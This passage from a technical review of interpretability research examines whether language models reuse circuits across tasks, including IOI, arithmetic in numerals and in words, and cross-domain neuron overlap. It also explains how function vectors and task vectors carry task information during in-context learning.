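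GPT-2 Small did worse on these prompts but still usually preferred "Mary". Its logit difference fell from 3.48 to 2.12 with one extra mention and to 1.23 with two. The original IOI circuit, which is meant to explain the model's behavior, had higher logit differences than the full model when run by itself, 2.72 with one extra mention and 3.17 with two.

Nainani and colleagues traced this to the way researchers test circuits. They replace everything outside the circuit with averages, including the routes from the second "Mary" to the heads that detect repetition. Those heads can then respond only to the second "John", so the circuit always suppresses "John", the wrong answer. One inhibition head attends about equally to both repeated names in the full model, but more than twice as much to "John" in the isolated circuit.

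To find out how the full model handles the variants, they repeated the path patching. The same 26 heads of the IOI circuit were important, and no others were. The new circuits also needed connections from the extra mentions of Mary, 10 for the first variant and 20 for the second, on top of the original 110. The overlap with the original circuit is therefore 100% of heads for both variants, and 92% and 85% of connections. With the added connections, the circuits reached about 77% and 78% of the full model's logit difference.

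This is good evidence that the model uses the same heads when the wording changes. It also shows that head overlap is a poor guide to performance, since the logit difference fell by almost two thirds even with 100% overlap. The overlap between Mondorf and colleagues' string-editing circuits was likewise a poor guide to which operations the circuits could perform.

### Predicting success from a reference circuit

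If a model reuses a circuit in a new setting, disrupting that circuit should affect the model's performance there, and how much the model uses the circuit should help predict success. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* tests the first prediction in Pythia-410M. The researchers selected eight heads using only prompts of repeated symbols, in which the number of Bs and Cs influenced the model's preference for "yes" or "no". They then gave the model sixteen written reports about an item and asked whether one state, such as open, had more support than another. Ablating the eight heads reduced accuracy by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random sets of heads from the same layers.

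De Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) examined the second prediction in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*. They gave 13 language models 2,000 addition and subtraction problems in numerals ("44 + 22 =") and the same problems written out in English, Spanish and Italian. The median model answered 87% of the numeric problems correctly, but the models did much worse on the written-out versions.

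To locate the circuit for numerals, they compared each problem x with a version x′ in which plus and minus signs were swapped. The model's own answers to the two are ŷ and ŷ′. For any prompt z, its preference between them is

m(z) = log P(ŷ | z) − log P(ŷ′ | z)

This is then rescaled to a value M, which is 0 on the swapped problem and 1 on the original. Each MLP neuron gets a score:

score = (activation on x − activation on x′) × (slope of M with respect to the activation)

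For example, suppose a neuron's activation is 3 on the original problem and 1 on the swapped one, and raising it slightly on the swapped problem increases M by 0.01 per unit. Its score is (3 − 1) × 0.01 = 0.02, so patching it should restore about 2% of the preference. This method, called attribution patching, estimates the effect of every neuron from two runs and one backward pass, whereas ordinary patching needs a separate run for each neuron. Using the model's own answers matters because the models are mostly wrong in Italian, and using the correct answers might identify a circuit that they don't use.

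De Varda and colleagues averaged each neuron's scores over all problems in numerals and took the top 1% of neurons as the numeric circuit. For each written format, they then measured the Jaccard overlap between that format's top 1% and the numeric circuit. They also calculated a loading for each problem in that format by adding up the scores of the neurons in the numeric circuit.

| Format | Median accuracy | Average overlap with numeric circuit | Correlation of overlap with accuracy, across models | Median correlation of loading with success, across problems |
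|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 36.4% | 0.145 | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| Spanish | 17.9% | 0.078 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| Italian | 6.8% | 0.069 | 0.47 (not significant) | 0.29 |

An overlap of 0.145 means that about a quarter of the neurons in one circuit are also in the other. By chance, two such circuits would have an overlap of 0.005. Models with more overlap between their English and numeric circuits tended to be more accurate in English, although 13 models is a small sample.

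The last column concerns individual problems within one model and one format. The correlation between loading and success was significant in 12 of the 13 models for English, 11 for Spanish and 9 for Italian. A correlation of 0.38 explains about 14% of the variation in success, so there are many exceptions. Loading predicted failure much better than success, because the models almost never solved a problem when loading was low but often still failed when it was high.

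De Varda and colleagues compared loading with four other predictors of whether Llama-3.1-8B will answer correctly. Two were probes, simple classifiers trained on the model's activations for 2,000 numeric problems. The other two were the probability the model gave its own answer and the entropy of its next-token prediction, which measures how spread out the prediction is across possible tokens. Loading did at least as well as either probe in every format, without needing any correct answers. Entropy accounted for about as much of the variation in success as loading did in English (11.9% against 11.0%), but for more in Spanish (20.4% against 5.3%) and Italian (11.1% against 6.0%). Loading still adds information that the other predictors don't contain.

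Prediction is a better test of reuse than overlap for two reasons. First, all the problems in one format use similar wording, so a neuron that merely handles English number words should be about equally active whether the model succeeds or fails. Such a neuron can raise the overlap between two circuits, but it can't easily explain why the model gets one English problem right and another wrong. Second, a prediction about individual problems can turn out to be wrong, whereas overlap has no natural threshold for success, and circuits for unrelated tasks overlap too.

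Problem difficulty could still explain why loading predicts success. The problems varied in the size of their numbers and in whether they had two or three terms, and the model might both engage the numeric circuit more and succeed more often on the easier ones. The comparison of predictors did not include difficulty.

Two further experiments support the link. In one, de Varda and colleagues patched the numeric circuit's neurons on each written problem. The more this restored the model's preference, the more likely the model was to solve that problem. Patching random neurons from the same layers predicted success much less well. In the other, they located the circuit using only numeric problems that Llama-3.1-8B got wrong. Loading on this circuit barely predicted success in the other formats, with correlations between −0.05 and 0.11. The neurons involved in correct arithmetic therefore seem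 to matter across formats, though de Varda and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know which computation those neurons perform.

### Larger and newer models

Detailed accounts of what individual heads do come mainly from GPT-2 Small and Medium, and they may not extend even to larger versions of GPT-2. Merullo and colleagues compared the ten heads that most directly affect the output in IOI with the ten that do so in Colored Objects. The two tasks shared five of these heads in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. Four of the top IOI heads in GPT-2 XL still acted as mover heads in Colored Objects, but they were not among the top ten for that task. Merullo and colleagues suggest that a larger model has more ways to produce the same result, so two tasks are less likely to depend on exactly the same heads.

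Larger models may therefore have several copies of a part that does one job, as the networks trained on double addition had two adders. These parts would be specialized but reused less, and counting shared heads would not distinguish circuits that use separate copies of the same part from unrelated circuits.

The arithmetic results come from much newer models, released between 2023 and 2025 and ranging from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, including versions of Qwen-3, Llama-3, Gemma-2 and OLMo-3. These models are still small compared with the leading commercial systems, and they were prompted to answer immediately, without written working. The study covers only MLP neurons at the last token of the prompt, so it doesn't show whether newer models also share the attention heads that select and copy information in GPT-2.

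## Whether shared circuit parts are specific to the tasks that share them

Li and Subramani examined whether tasks share circuit parts simply because every task needs them. In five language models of 2.6 to 4 billion parameters, they ablated the circuit for each of six tasks and tested the model on the others. The results depended heavily on whether the circuits consisted of whole components or single neurons.

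The tasks are two-digit addition, logical expressions such as "true and (false or true)", IOI, a multiple-choice question about the colour of an object described in the prompt, and two sets of multiple-choice science questions, ARC Easy and ARC Challenge. The models are Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, each with and without instruction tuning, and Qwen3 4B.

### Scoring the parts

Li and Subramani chose the parts of each circuit with two methods that build on attribution patching, which estimates a part's effect by multiplying the change in its activation by the slope of the answer's score. This can badly underestimate the effect if the score is flat where the slope is measured. Suppose the score rises one-for-one with an activation until the activation reaches 1, and then stays constant. If the activation is 3 on the original prompt and 0 on the altered one, patching it would lower the score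 by 1. But the slope at 3 is zero, so attribution patching gives an estimated effect of zero.

EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients) instead averages the slope over several points between the two prompts. Li and Subramani use five, starting at the altered prompt and moving a fifth of the way each time. If the activation rises evenly from 0 to 3, its values at these points are 0, 0.6, 1.2, 1.8 and 2.4, and the slopes are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. The average slope is 0.4, so the part's score is 3 × 0.4 = 1.2, close to the true effect of 1. The second method, relevance patching (RelP), keeps the simple product but computes the slope differently, so that the total credit stays constant as it passes back from layer to layer.

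### Consistency, necessity and specificity

Li and Subramani extracted a circuit for each of 1,000 examples per task, keeping the 10% of parts with the highest scores. A task's consensus circuit consists of the parts that appear in at least half of these circuits.

A circuit is consistent if the model uses mostly the same parts on every example. Li and Subramani measure this as the average share of an example's circuit that belongs to the consensus circuit, which contains the parts that appear in at least half of the examples' circuits. In Gemma 2 2B, an example's circuit has 24 components, so if 21 of them are in the consensus circuit, the share is 88%. If the circuits were random, practically no part would appear in half of them, and the share would be about zero.

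Li and Subramani then used ablation to test whether the consensus circuit matters. They set its parts to zero and measured accuracy on 200 new examples, and did the same with a matching random set of other parts. Necessity is the difference between the two accuracies, divided by the model's normal accuracy.

The specificity gap is the accuracy a task loses when its own circuit is ablated, minus the average accuracy it loses when each of the other five tasks' circuits is ablated. For example, if addition loses 80 points without its own circuit and an average of 79 without each of the others, the gap is 1 point, so the addition circuit is hardly specific to addition.

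| Parts | Method | Consistency (median) | Necessity (mean) | Specificity gap (mean, points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 |
| MLP neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 |
| MLP neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 |

Circuits of heads and MLP blocks are thus consistent but not specific, while the reverse is true of neuron circuits. The pattern was similar when Li and Subramani replaced activations with averages instead of zeros, with gaps of 1.6 and 6.9 points for components and 36.1 and 30.7 points for neurons.

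### Most of the shared components are MLP blocks

In Gemma 2 2B, the EAP-IG circuit for addition contains about 24 of the model's 26 MLP blocks. Removing nearly all of a model's MLP blocks probably ruins its performance on any task, which would explain why removing another task's circuit hurts performance about as much as removing the task's own. The necessity scores for the Gemma models are also hard to interpret, because there are not 24 other MLP blocks to remove as a matching control.

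The circuits in the Llama and Qwen models are less extreme, but their gaps under EAP-IG are also small, between −0.6 and 2.7 points. In Llama-3.2-3B, the six consensus circuits share 17 components, 14 of which are MLP blocks. Every addition problem's circuit includes all 28 MLP blocks, so addition shares every MLP block that another task uses. The other five circuits contain between 16 and 21 MLP blocks each. If these were chosen at random, only about three would be common to all six tasks, so the tasks seem to depend on the same blocks. What those blocks compute is unknown, but Li and Subramani suggest that they store knowledge or turn tokens into a form that later layers can use.

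The other three shared components are attention heads. Li and Subramani measured what they attend to on 16 prompts from each task. One head sends 76% of its attention to the token that marks the beginning of the text, a common pattern in heads that have nothing useful to attend to. Another sends 74% of its attention to the body of the prompt and picks out the tokens that matter for the task: digits in addition, logical values in the Boolean task and names in IOI. The third divides its attention between the beginning token and the body of the prompt, and in the multiple-choice tasks it attends to the answer labels more than about 90% of heads do.

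The second head is plausibly a task-general component, since selecting the relevant words could be the same operation in each task. Unrelated tasks would then share the head because they share a computation, and its lack of specificity would not be a flaw. Li and Subramani note that models may develop reusable parts of this kind. But an attention pattern shows only which words a head attends to, so this head might do something different with them in each task.

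They also separated components shared by two circuits from those found in only one, this time using only components that appear in every example's circuit. Ablating the shared components did the most damage in every task but addition. Ablating components exclusive to one task's circuit usually harmed other tasks at least as much as that task. The components exclusive to addition's circuit, however, accounted for 95% of accuracy on addition, against an average of 25% on the other tasks. So the models contain components fairly specific to addition, but ablating the whole circuit does not reveal them.

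Merullo and colleagues found an overlap of 0.78 between the names and colours tasks. This result does not have the same weakness, because they counted only attention heads and found almost no overlap between either task and the greater-than task. To show that the shared heads are not simply useful everywhere, one would still need to ablate them and test unrelated tasks.

### The method matters as much as the task

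At the level of attention heads and MLP blocks, the circuits that EAP-IG and RelP find for the same task have an average Jaccard overlap of 0.23. Circuits for two different tasks have an average overlap of 0.56 when both are found with EAP-IG and about 0.38 when both are found with RelP. The components in a circuit therefore depend more on the method used to find it than on the task.

Part of the reason is that the methods tend to select different parts. In the instruction-tuned Gemma model, for example, the EAP-IG circuit for IOI is 95% MLP blocks, whereas the RelP circuit is 73% attention heads. But removing RelP component circuits did little more damage than removing random sets (necessity 0.11). The larger specificity gap under RelP also comes entirely from the two Gemma models (13.1 and 13.7 points); in the other three models, it is between −1.0 and 1.1 points. The gap is therefore weak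 evidence that RelP finds task-specific components.

At the neuron level, the two methods' circuits for the same task overlap by 0.16. This is low, but higher than the average overlap between different tasks, which is at most 0.12 in every model. Neuron circuits therefore contain information about the task that does not depend on which of the two methods is used.

### Specific neurons that rarely recur

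The apparent task specificity of neuron circuits is hard to interpret because the circuits differ so much between examples of the same task. Each example's circuit contains tens of thousands of neurons, most of which are absent from most other examples' circuits. If two addition problems share so few neurons, the lack of shared neurons between addition and logic is weak evidence that the model computes them differently.

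The ablation results are better evidence, because the consensus circuits contain only neurons that recur, and removing them hurts their own task much more than others. The circuits vary greatly in size, which makes some comparisons unfair, but sometimes a task's own circuit has the larger effect despite being smaller. In Gemma 2 2B, the ARC Challenge circuit has about 170 neurons, while the other tasks' circuits average about 2,600. Ablating the ARC Challenge circuit still removed at least 55% of the model's normal accuracy on that task, while ablating the other circuits removed at most 31% on average.

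IOI is an exception, since ablating its neuron circuit doesn't change the model's accuracy on the task. One likely reason is that attention heads perform much of the computation, and circuits made only of MLP neurons leave them out. Another reason emerged when Li and Subramani repeated the experiment on Gemma 2 2B with the features of a sparse autoencoder, an additional network that learns to express the model's activations as combinations of features, only a few of which are active at a time.

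Ablating the 256 features that recur across indirect object identification (IOI) examples left accuracy at 100%. Ablating the top 10% of features for each example reduced the log-probability of the correct name by 12 to 20, making it at least 160,000 times less likely. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features encode the prompt template, while the features that select the name differ between examples. A circuit built from recurring features can therefore capture what the prompts have in common but miss the computation being studied.

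Feature circuits were otherwise about as specific as neuron circuits, with gaps of 28.3% and 29.7% of normal accuracy respectively, and had roughly a tenth as many parts. They were more consistent on average (17.3% versus 9.4%), but most of this difference came from addition. So, at least in this model, replacing polysemantic neurons with learned features did not produce circuits that were both consistent and specific.

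### Four domains in larger models

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models have a modular organization resembling that of the human brain, in which separate networks support language, formal reasoning, reasoning about the physical world and reasoning about other people. The researchers tested 46 tasks from these four domains in six instruction-tuned models with 24 to 123 billion parameters.

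Each task consists of pairs of prompts that differ slightly but have different answers, such as 132 − 129 and 130 − 129. Han and colleagues kept only the pairs in which the model answered both prompts correctly. They scored every MLP neuron at the last token by attribution patching, summed each neuron's scores over all examples of a task, and kept the top 0.1% of neurons, which was between 1,311 and 2,523 per task, depending on the model.

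To test causal effects, they ran each task while setting the neurons selected for another task to their values on the altered prompt. If the altered prompt is 130 − 129, these neurons carry information that points to 1 instead of 3. The last two columns of the table give the accuracy lost, in percentage points, when the selected neurons come from a task in the domain named on the left.

| Domain | Tasks | Overlap within the domain | Overlap with other domains | Loss on tasks in the same domain | Loss on tasks in other domains |
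|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 |

Across all pairs of tasks, the overlap is 12.9% within domains and 3.0% between them, and accuracy falls by 25.9 points within domains and 2.5 between them. The difference in accuracy loss was not statistically significant for social reasoning. An algorithm that sorted the tasks into four groups by overlap alone largely recovered the four domains.

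These results show reuse as well as specialization, since the loss columns exclude the task for which the neurons were selected. Neurons chosen for one kind of arithmetic or logic problem also matter for others. But some of the sharing within domains is almost unavoidable because the tasks themselves overlap. About two thirds of all within-domain pairs come from formal reasoning, where the tasks include the same arithmetic in numerals and in words. One code task mixes five patterns, including loops and conditionals, while two others consist only of loops or only of conditionals.

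### How much sharing between domains is left

Han and colleagues measure overlap with the raw Jaccard index, on which random circuits of this size would score about 0.05%. The 3.0% they observed between domains is about 60 times that. For a circuit of 1,311 neurons, it means about 76 are also in the other task's circuit, compared with one or two expected by chance.

The true chance level is somewhat higher, because the selected neurons must have positive scores and are concentrated in the middle and late layers. It would have to be many times higher to explain the overlap, though. The domains are largely separate, but they are not isolated from one another, and it would be useful to know what the shared neurons do. The amount of sharing also depends on how many neurons count as part of the circuit:

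| Neurons kept per task | Overlap within domains | Overlap between domains | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 0.03% |
| 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 0.05% |
| 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 2.6% |

With 5% of the neurons, tasks from different domains share almost as much as tasks from the same domain. The researchers repeated the ablation experiment on Qwen2.5-32B at each threshold. Between the strictest threshold and the loosest, the average loss in other domains rose from about 1 point to 17, while the loss within domains rose from 15 to 43. The neurons with the strongest influence on a task are therefore the most specific to it, and the weaker ones are used more widely.

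The size of the losses also depends on how the neurons are ablated. For formal reasoning in Qwen2.5-32B, inserting values from the altered prompt caused a loss of 32.9 points within the domain and 2.7 in other domains. Setting the neurons to zero caused losses of only 6.2 and 0.7. The loss is larger within the domain under both methods, but much of the 32.9-point loss comes from giving the model evidence for the wrong answer.

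Tasks in one domain also use similar words, so Han and colleagues checked whether similarity between prompts could explain the overlap. Grouping the tasks by sentence embeddings, which represent meaning numerically, recovered the domains much less accurately than grouping them by neuron overlap (0.39 against 0.78, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). Tasks in the same domain still overlapped more after the researchers controlled for embedding similarity, but the effect was much smaller than when they controlled for cruder measures of similarity (a coefficient of 0.14 instead of 0.38 to 0.47). Prompt meaning therefore probably accounts for a fair amount of the sharing.

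They also ran the analysis on GPT-2 Small, which can do the language tasks but almost none of the others. Most of the separation between domains disappeared, except between language and everything else. This is good evidence that the four domains are not an artifact of the method. It does not show that the domains come from reasoning, because the larger models also represent the meaning of the prompts better than GPT-2 Small does, which could explain the separation.

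### The same expression with different instructions

*Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano, 2026) used more closely matched tasks to separate what a model has to do from the text it reads. In one task the model calculates 2 * 1 + 3, and in another it spells out the same expression as "two times one plus three". Other tasks present the calculation in words, test grammar and word meaning, or pose word problems, which the models mostly got wrong.

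They used EAP-IG to select the top 2.5% of connections for each of ten tasks in five models with up to about 8 billion parameters. Besides overlap between circuits, they measured whether one task's circuit could support another task. They ran the second task with only the first task's connections intact and set the rest to their values on an altered prompt. The score, called faithfulness, is 1 if the circuit preserves the full model's preference for the right answer and 0 if it does no better than the altered prompt.

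Calculating in numerals and calculating in words had relatively similar circuits, which agrees with de Varda and colleagues' finding that the neurons for numerical arithmetic help to predict success on problems written in words. The two tasks that convert between numerals and words also had circuits relatively similar to each other. Calculating an expression and spelling it out did not, even though both tasks took the same input. The circuits for arithmetic and for grammar overlapped little and mostly could not support each other's tasks.

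The most demanding comparison used two tasks that require the model to work out how parts of an expression are grouped. The arithmetic task is to name the first term to calculate in an expression such as 6 + 2 * 5, where the answer is 2 * 5. The language task is to find the head word of the lowest constituent in a sentence such as "many students study". If the models had a general procedure for parsing nested structures, both tasks would probably use it, but neither circuit could do the other's task. The circuit for calculation did not fully support the arithmetic parsing task either, so the models may calculate without parsing expressions as a person would. In that case, the two parsing tasks are a weaker test of reuse than they seem.

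Kisako and colleagues point out that low overlap does not by itself prove that circuits are independent, because a few shared connections may matter much more than their number suggests. Fixing the size of circuits can also make them seem less specific to their tasks than they are. In Llama-3.1-8B, the fixed-size circuit for spelling out expressions supported calculation reasonably well. In Qwen3-8B, when each circuit was the smallest that achieved a faithfulness of 0.85 on its own task, the spelling circuits transferred much less. Kisako and colleagues attribute the transfer at fixed size to connections that spelling did not need.

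### Unit size, model size and pooling

Li and Subramani's results appear to conflict with those of Han and colleagues mostly because the two studies count different units. Han and colleagues did not test whole heads or MLP blocks, and both groups found that unrelated tasks share few neurons. Tasks can share nearly all of their MLP blocks and still use largely separate neurons inside them.

Model size explains less of the variation in task specificity. Neuron circuits were specific even in the models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters. Among the six larger models, the ratio of within-domain to cross-domain overlap ranges from 3.5 to 5.9, with no clear trend by size. It is 3.5 in both a 24-billion and a 70-billion-parameter model, and 4.3 in the largest. Heads and MLP blocks might still be more task-specific in larger models, which have more of them to divide between tasks, but neither study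 tests this.

The third difference is how the studies pool examples. Han and colleagues add up each neuron's scores over a whole task before choosing the top 0.1%. This favours neurons that matter on many examples or matter a lot on a few, and it produces one circuit per task even if the examples don't share one. Their findings are therefore compatible with the very low consistency of neuron circuits in the smaller models. They show that the pooled neurons for a task are mostly specific to its domain, but not that the model uses the same neurons each time it does the task.

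### When one circuit contains two mechanisms

In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) examined the effect of pooling by mixing examples of two tasks in equal numbers and applying the usual procedure for finding a single circuit. One mixture combined addition with entity binding, in which the model reads which object is in which box and must then name the object in a given box.

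In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the addition circuit had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on entity binding. The entity-binding circuit scored 0.60 on its own task and 0.12 on addition. A circuit found from a mixture of the two tasks scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding, so it did at least as well on each task as the circuit made for that task. Of its connections, 28% were in both original circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither. The procedure had combined two different circuits, which the faithfulness scores alone would not have shown.

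The same problem can arise within a single task if a model solves different versions of it differently. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the syntax, complexity or subject matter but keeping the rule that determines the answer. For example, they changed the number of people in an IOI sentence, or which box the question is about. They made 136 comparisons, each between two variants in one of three models.

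| Does each circuit work on the other variant? | Pairs | Median overlap of connections |
|---|---|---|
| Both do | 43 | 0.54 |
| Only one does | 86 | 0.55 |
| Neither does | 7 | 0.45 |

Overlap hardly distinguishes circuits that work on both variants from those that work on only one. All three median overlaps are far above the 0.026 expected for random circuits of this size, which contain 5% of the connections. Two variants can therefore need different circuits even when those circuits share far more connections than expected by chance.

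In most of the one-way cases, one circuit may contain the parts the other uses plus additional ones. The seven cases in which neither circuit works on the other variant, all from IOI and entity binding, are stronger evidence for different mechanisms. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first object in the prompt has a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth. The overlap between circuits also falls steadily, from 0.60–0.76 for neighbouring positions to 0.41 for the first and eighth.

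Rai and colleagues propose recording which connections matter for each example, grouping examples with similar patterns, and then finding a circuit for each group. Without being told which examples belonged to which task, this method separated the tasks in every mixture they tried. It also separated the variants in all seven cases where neither variant's circuit worked on the other variant. The groups' circuits divided clearly between the two variants in only four of those seven cases. For most other pairs of variants, they showed no more structure than circuits from random groups.

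## Function vectors and task vectors

Given the prompt "hot: cold, big: small, fast:", a language model will usually continue with "slow". The prompt doesn't name the task, so the model has to infer from the two examples that it should give the opposite. Researchers call this in-context learning, because the model learns the task from its context without changing its weights. If the examples are "France: Paris, Japan: Tokyo", the same weights produce capital cities, so the model's activations must contain information that identifies the task. Several groups have tried to find which parts carry this information and whether they are the same for every task.

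### Extracting a function vector

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, began with a crude test on GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model. They ran it on many prompts with antonym examples and averaged the residual stream at the last token after layer 12. When they gave the model single words with no examples and added this average at the same place, it produced the opposite 24.3% of the time, so the average contains information about the task.

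To find out which attention heads supply this information, they used a more precise procedure:

1. Collect prompts for one task that the model answers correctly, and average each head's output at the last token over these prompts.
2. Shuffle the answers in a prompt, for example to "hot: small, big: cold, fast:", so that the examples no longer follow a rule.
3. Run the model on the shuffled prompt, but replace one head's output with its average from step 1. The head's score is the resulting gain in the probability of the right answer.
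4. Average each head's scores over all prompts and all tasks, and keep the heads with the highest averages.
5. For each task, add up the average outputs of these heads from step 1. The sum is the function vector.
6. Add the function vector to the residual stream at the last token of a new prompt, about a third of the way through the layers.

In symbols, the score of head h on a shuffled prompt is

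score(h) = P(right answer | h replaced by its task average) − P(right answer)

and the function vector for task t, with ā(h, t) as the average output of head h on that task, is

v_t = Σ ā(h, t), summed over the selected heads

For example, if "slow" has a probability of 0.05 on the shuffled prompt and 0.08 after the replacement, the head scores 0.03. Adding the heads' outputs makes sense because each head already adds its output to the residual stream. Todd and colleagues kept 10 of GPT-J's 448 heads, and 100 in the largest model they studied, Llama 2 70B.

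### What the vectors do

They built function vectors for more than 40 simple tasks and concentrated on six: antonyms, capitalizing a word, capital cities, English-to-French translation, past tense and plurals. The table gives average percentage accuracy on these six, counting only the questions that a model answers correctly when it sees ten proper examples.

| Model | Shuffled examples | Shuffled examples plus vector | No examples | No examples plus vector |
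|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 39.1 | 90.8 | 5.5 | 57.5 |
| GPT-NeoX | 32.5 | 90.7 | 6.7 | 57.1 |
| Llama 2 70B | 52.3 | 96.5 | 8.2 | 83.8 |

The vectors work better with shuffled examples than with none, probably because shuffled examples still give some information about the task. A shuffled list of countries and capitals, for instance, still shows that the answer should be a city. With no examples, the layer average from the first test raised GPT-J's accuracy on the six tasks only to 9.5%, so selecting heads makes a large difference. On 34 further tasks without examples, function vectors raised accuracy to 46.1% in GPT-J and 74.2% in Llama 2 70B.

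The vectors also work in ordinary sentences. After 'When I think of the word "x", it usually means', GPT-J gives the opposite of x 0.3% of the time without the antonym vector and 67.7% of the time with it. Given the French vector, it completes 'The word "daily" means' with "tous les jours".

A function vector is the same for every question in a task, so it can't contain the answers. The antonym vector leads to "slow" after "fast" and to "cold" after "hot", so other parts of the model must combine it with the input word. The vectors also lose most of their effect when added in late layers. This suggests that they don't work just by raising the scores of likely answers, since that should still work in late layers.

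Todd and colleagues also tested this idea by converting each vector into scores for output words. The vector for capital cities gave city names, and the one for plurals gave plural nouns. They then built new vectors that produced the same top 100 words. The new vector for capital cities reached 58.1% accuracy, compared with 83.2% for the original, but the one for antonyms reached only 4.8%, compared with 48.2%. The list of likely answers therefore accounts for part of the effect of some vectors, but rarely all of it.

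### What the tasks share

The ten selected heads in GPT-J are the same for antonyms, capital cities and translation, but their average outputs differ between tasks. In every task, they attend mainly to the answers in the examples ("cold" and "small" in the opening prompt). They may therefore be task-general components that read the example answers and send information about the task to the last token. Todd and colleagues did not work out how a head turns "cold" and "small" into a signal for "opposite".

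Even if antonym and translation tasks share the heads that identify the task, they could use different components to carry it out, so those that turn "fast" into "slow" might play no part in translation. Han and colleagues found that tasks from different domains use mostly separate neurons, which makes this plausible.

The selection method also favours a shared set of heads because it averages scores over all tasks, returning one list even if different tasks depend on different heads in it. The success of the vectors shows that these heads together are enough for many tasks, but not that every task needs all of them.

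### Adding vectors together

If the vectors have reusable parts, it may be possible to build a vector for one task from those for others. Todd and colleagues took vectors for repeating the first item of a list, repeating the last item, and naming the capital of the first country in a list, and combined them:

last capital = last item + first capital − first item

For "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France", the result should be "Paris". The table shows the accuracy of GPT-J in per cent on seven tasks of this kind. Here the researchers counted all questions, including those the model gets wrong when given examples.

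| Task, applied to the last item | Ten examples, no vector | Vector extracted from examples | Combined vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital city | 32 | 15 | 60 |
| Company that makes a product | 35 | 30 | 41 |
| Capitalize | 91 | 64 | 76 |
| Past tense | 89 | 18 | 29 |
| Plural | 90 | 28 | 29 |
| French translation | 45 | 16 | 6 |
| Antonym | 25 | 2 | 7 |

The combined vector was more accurate than the extracted one in every task but translation, and for capital cities it was also more accurate than ten examples. Todd and colleagues suggest that choosing a word from the list and transforming it use different mechanisms, each of which a vector can trigger. If so, the model would reuse the same "choose the last item" operation whatever transformation follows. But on past tenses and plurals, the combined vectors reached only about a third of the accuracy that examples give, so this can't be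 the whole explanation. Arithmetic on the rule inputs of the recurrent networks described earlier also worked for some tasks and failed for others.

### Forming a rule and applying it

In work from the same period, Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, used the whole residual stream activation at one token instead of the outputs of selected heads. They proposed that the model's earlier layers form a rule from the examples, and its later layers apply the rule to the question. If T is the model, S the examples and x the question, then

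T([S, x]) = f(x; θ), with θ = A(S)

Here A is the process that forms the rule, θ is the task vector and f is the process that applies it.

These steps can overlap in an ordinary run, since the earlier layers already have access to the question and the later layers still have access to the examples. To separate them, Hendel and colleagues gave the model examples such as "apple → red, lime → green", followed by an irrelevant question, "plum →", and stored the activation at the last arrow after layer L. They then ran the model on "corn →" alone and replaced the activation at the arrow after layer L with the stored one. The stored activation contains nothing about corn and the second prompt contains no examples, so a correct answer ("yellow") must come from applying the stored rule.

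They tested this on 18 tasks and seven models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters. The method kept about 80% to 90% of the accuracy the models had with examples, compared with 10% to 20% when they had neither examples nor a task vector. L was the layer that worked best on separate data.

They also tested whether the model relies on the task vector when examples are available, by giving it examples of one task and inserting the vector for another. With past-tense examples and a vector for the "-ing" form, the model produced the "-ing" form 95% of the time. In two other pairs of tasks, it followed the vector 77% and 78% of the time.

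This shows where the task information is, but provides little evidence that tasks reuse the same components. The activation after layer L contains the output of every earlier head and MLP block at that token, so it doesn't identify which of them formed the rule. The later layers might also use different components to apply each rule. Hendel and colleagues acknowledge that they don't explain how the model forms or uses the vector. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that the vector is a weighted sum of the examples, but calls the mechanism poorly understood.

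Hendel and colleagues borrowed the term "task vector" from research on fine-tuning, where it means a model's weights after training on a task minus its weights before. Adding such a vector changes the model's weights. The vectors in this section change only the activations during one run, so evidence about one kind does not carry over to the other.

### Function-vector heads and induction heads

Induction heads are another possible explanation of in-context learning. When a token appears for the second time, an induction head attends to the token that followed it the first time, which helps the model repeat the earlier sequence. But simple copying can't complete "fast:" in the opening prompt, because "fast" has not appeared before.

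Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To find induction heads, they gave each model a sequence of 50 random tokens twice in a row and measured each head's attention from a token in the second copy to the token after its first occurrence. To find function-vector heads, they used Todd and colleagues' score on 37 tasks. They took the top 2% of heads on each measure.

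In seven models, no head was both an induction head and a function-vector head. In the other five, 5% to 15% of the induction heads were also function-vector heads. Even so, in most models the typical function-vector head had a higher induction score than 90% to 95% of all heads.

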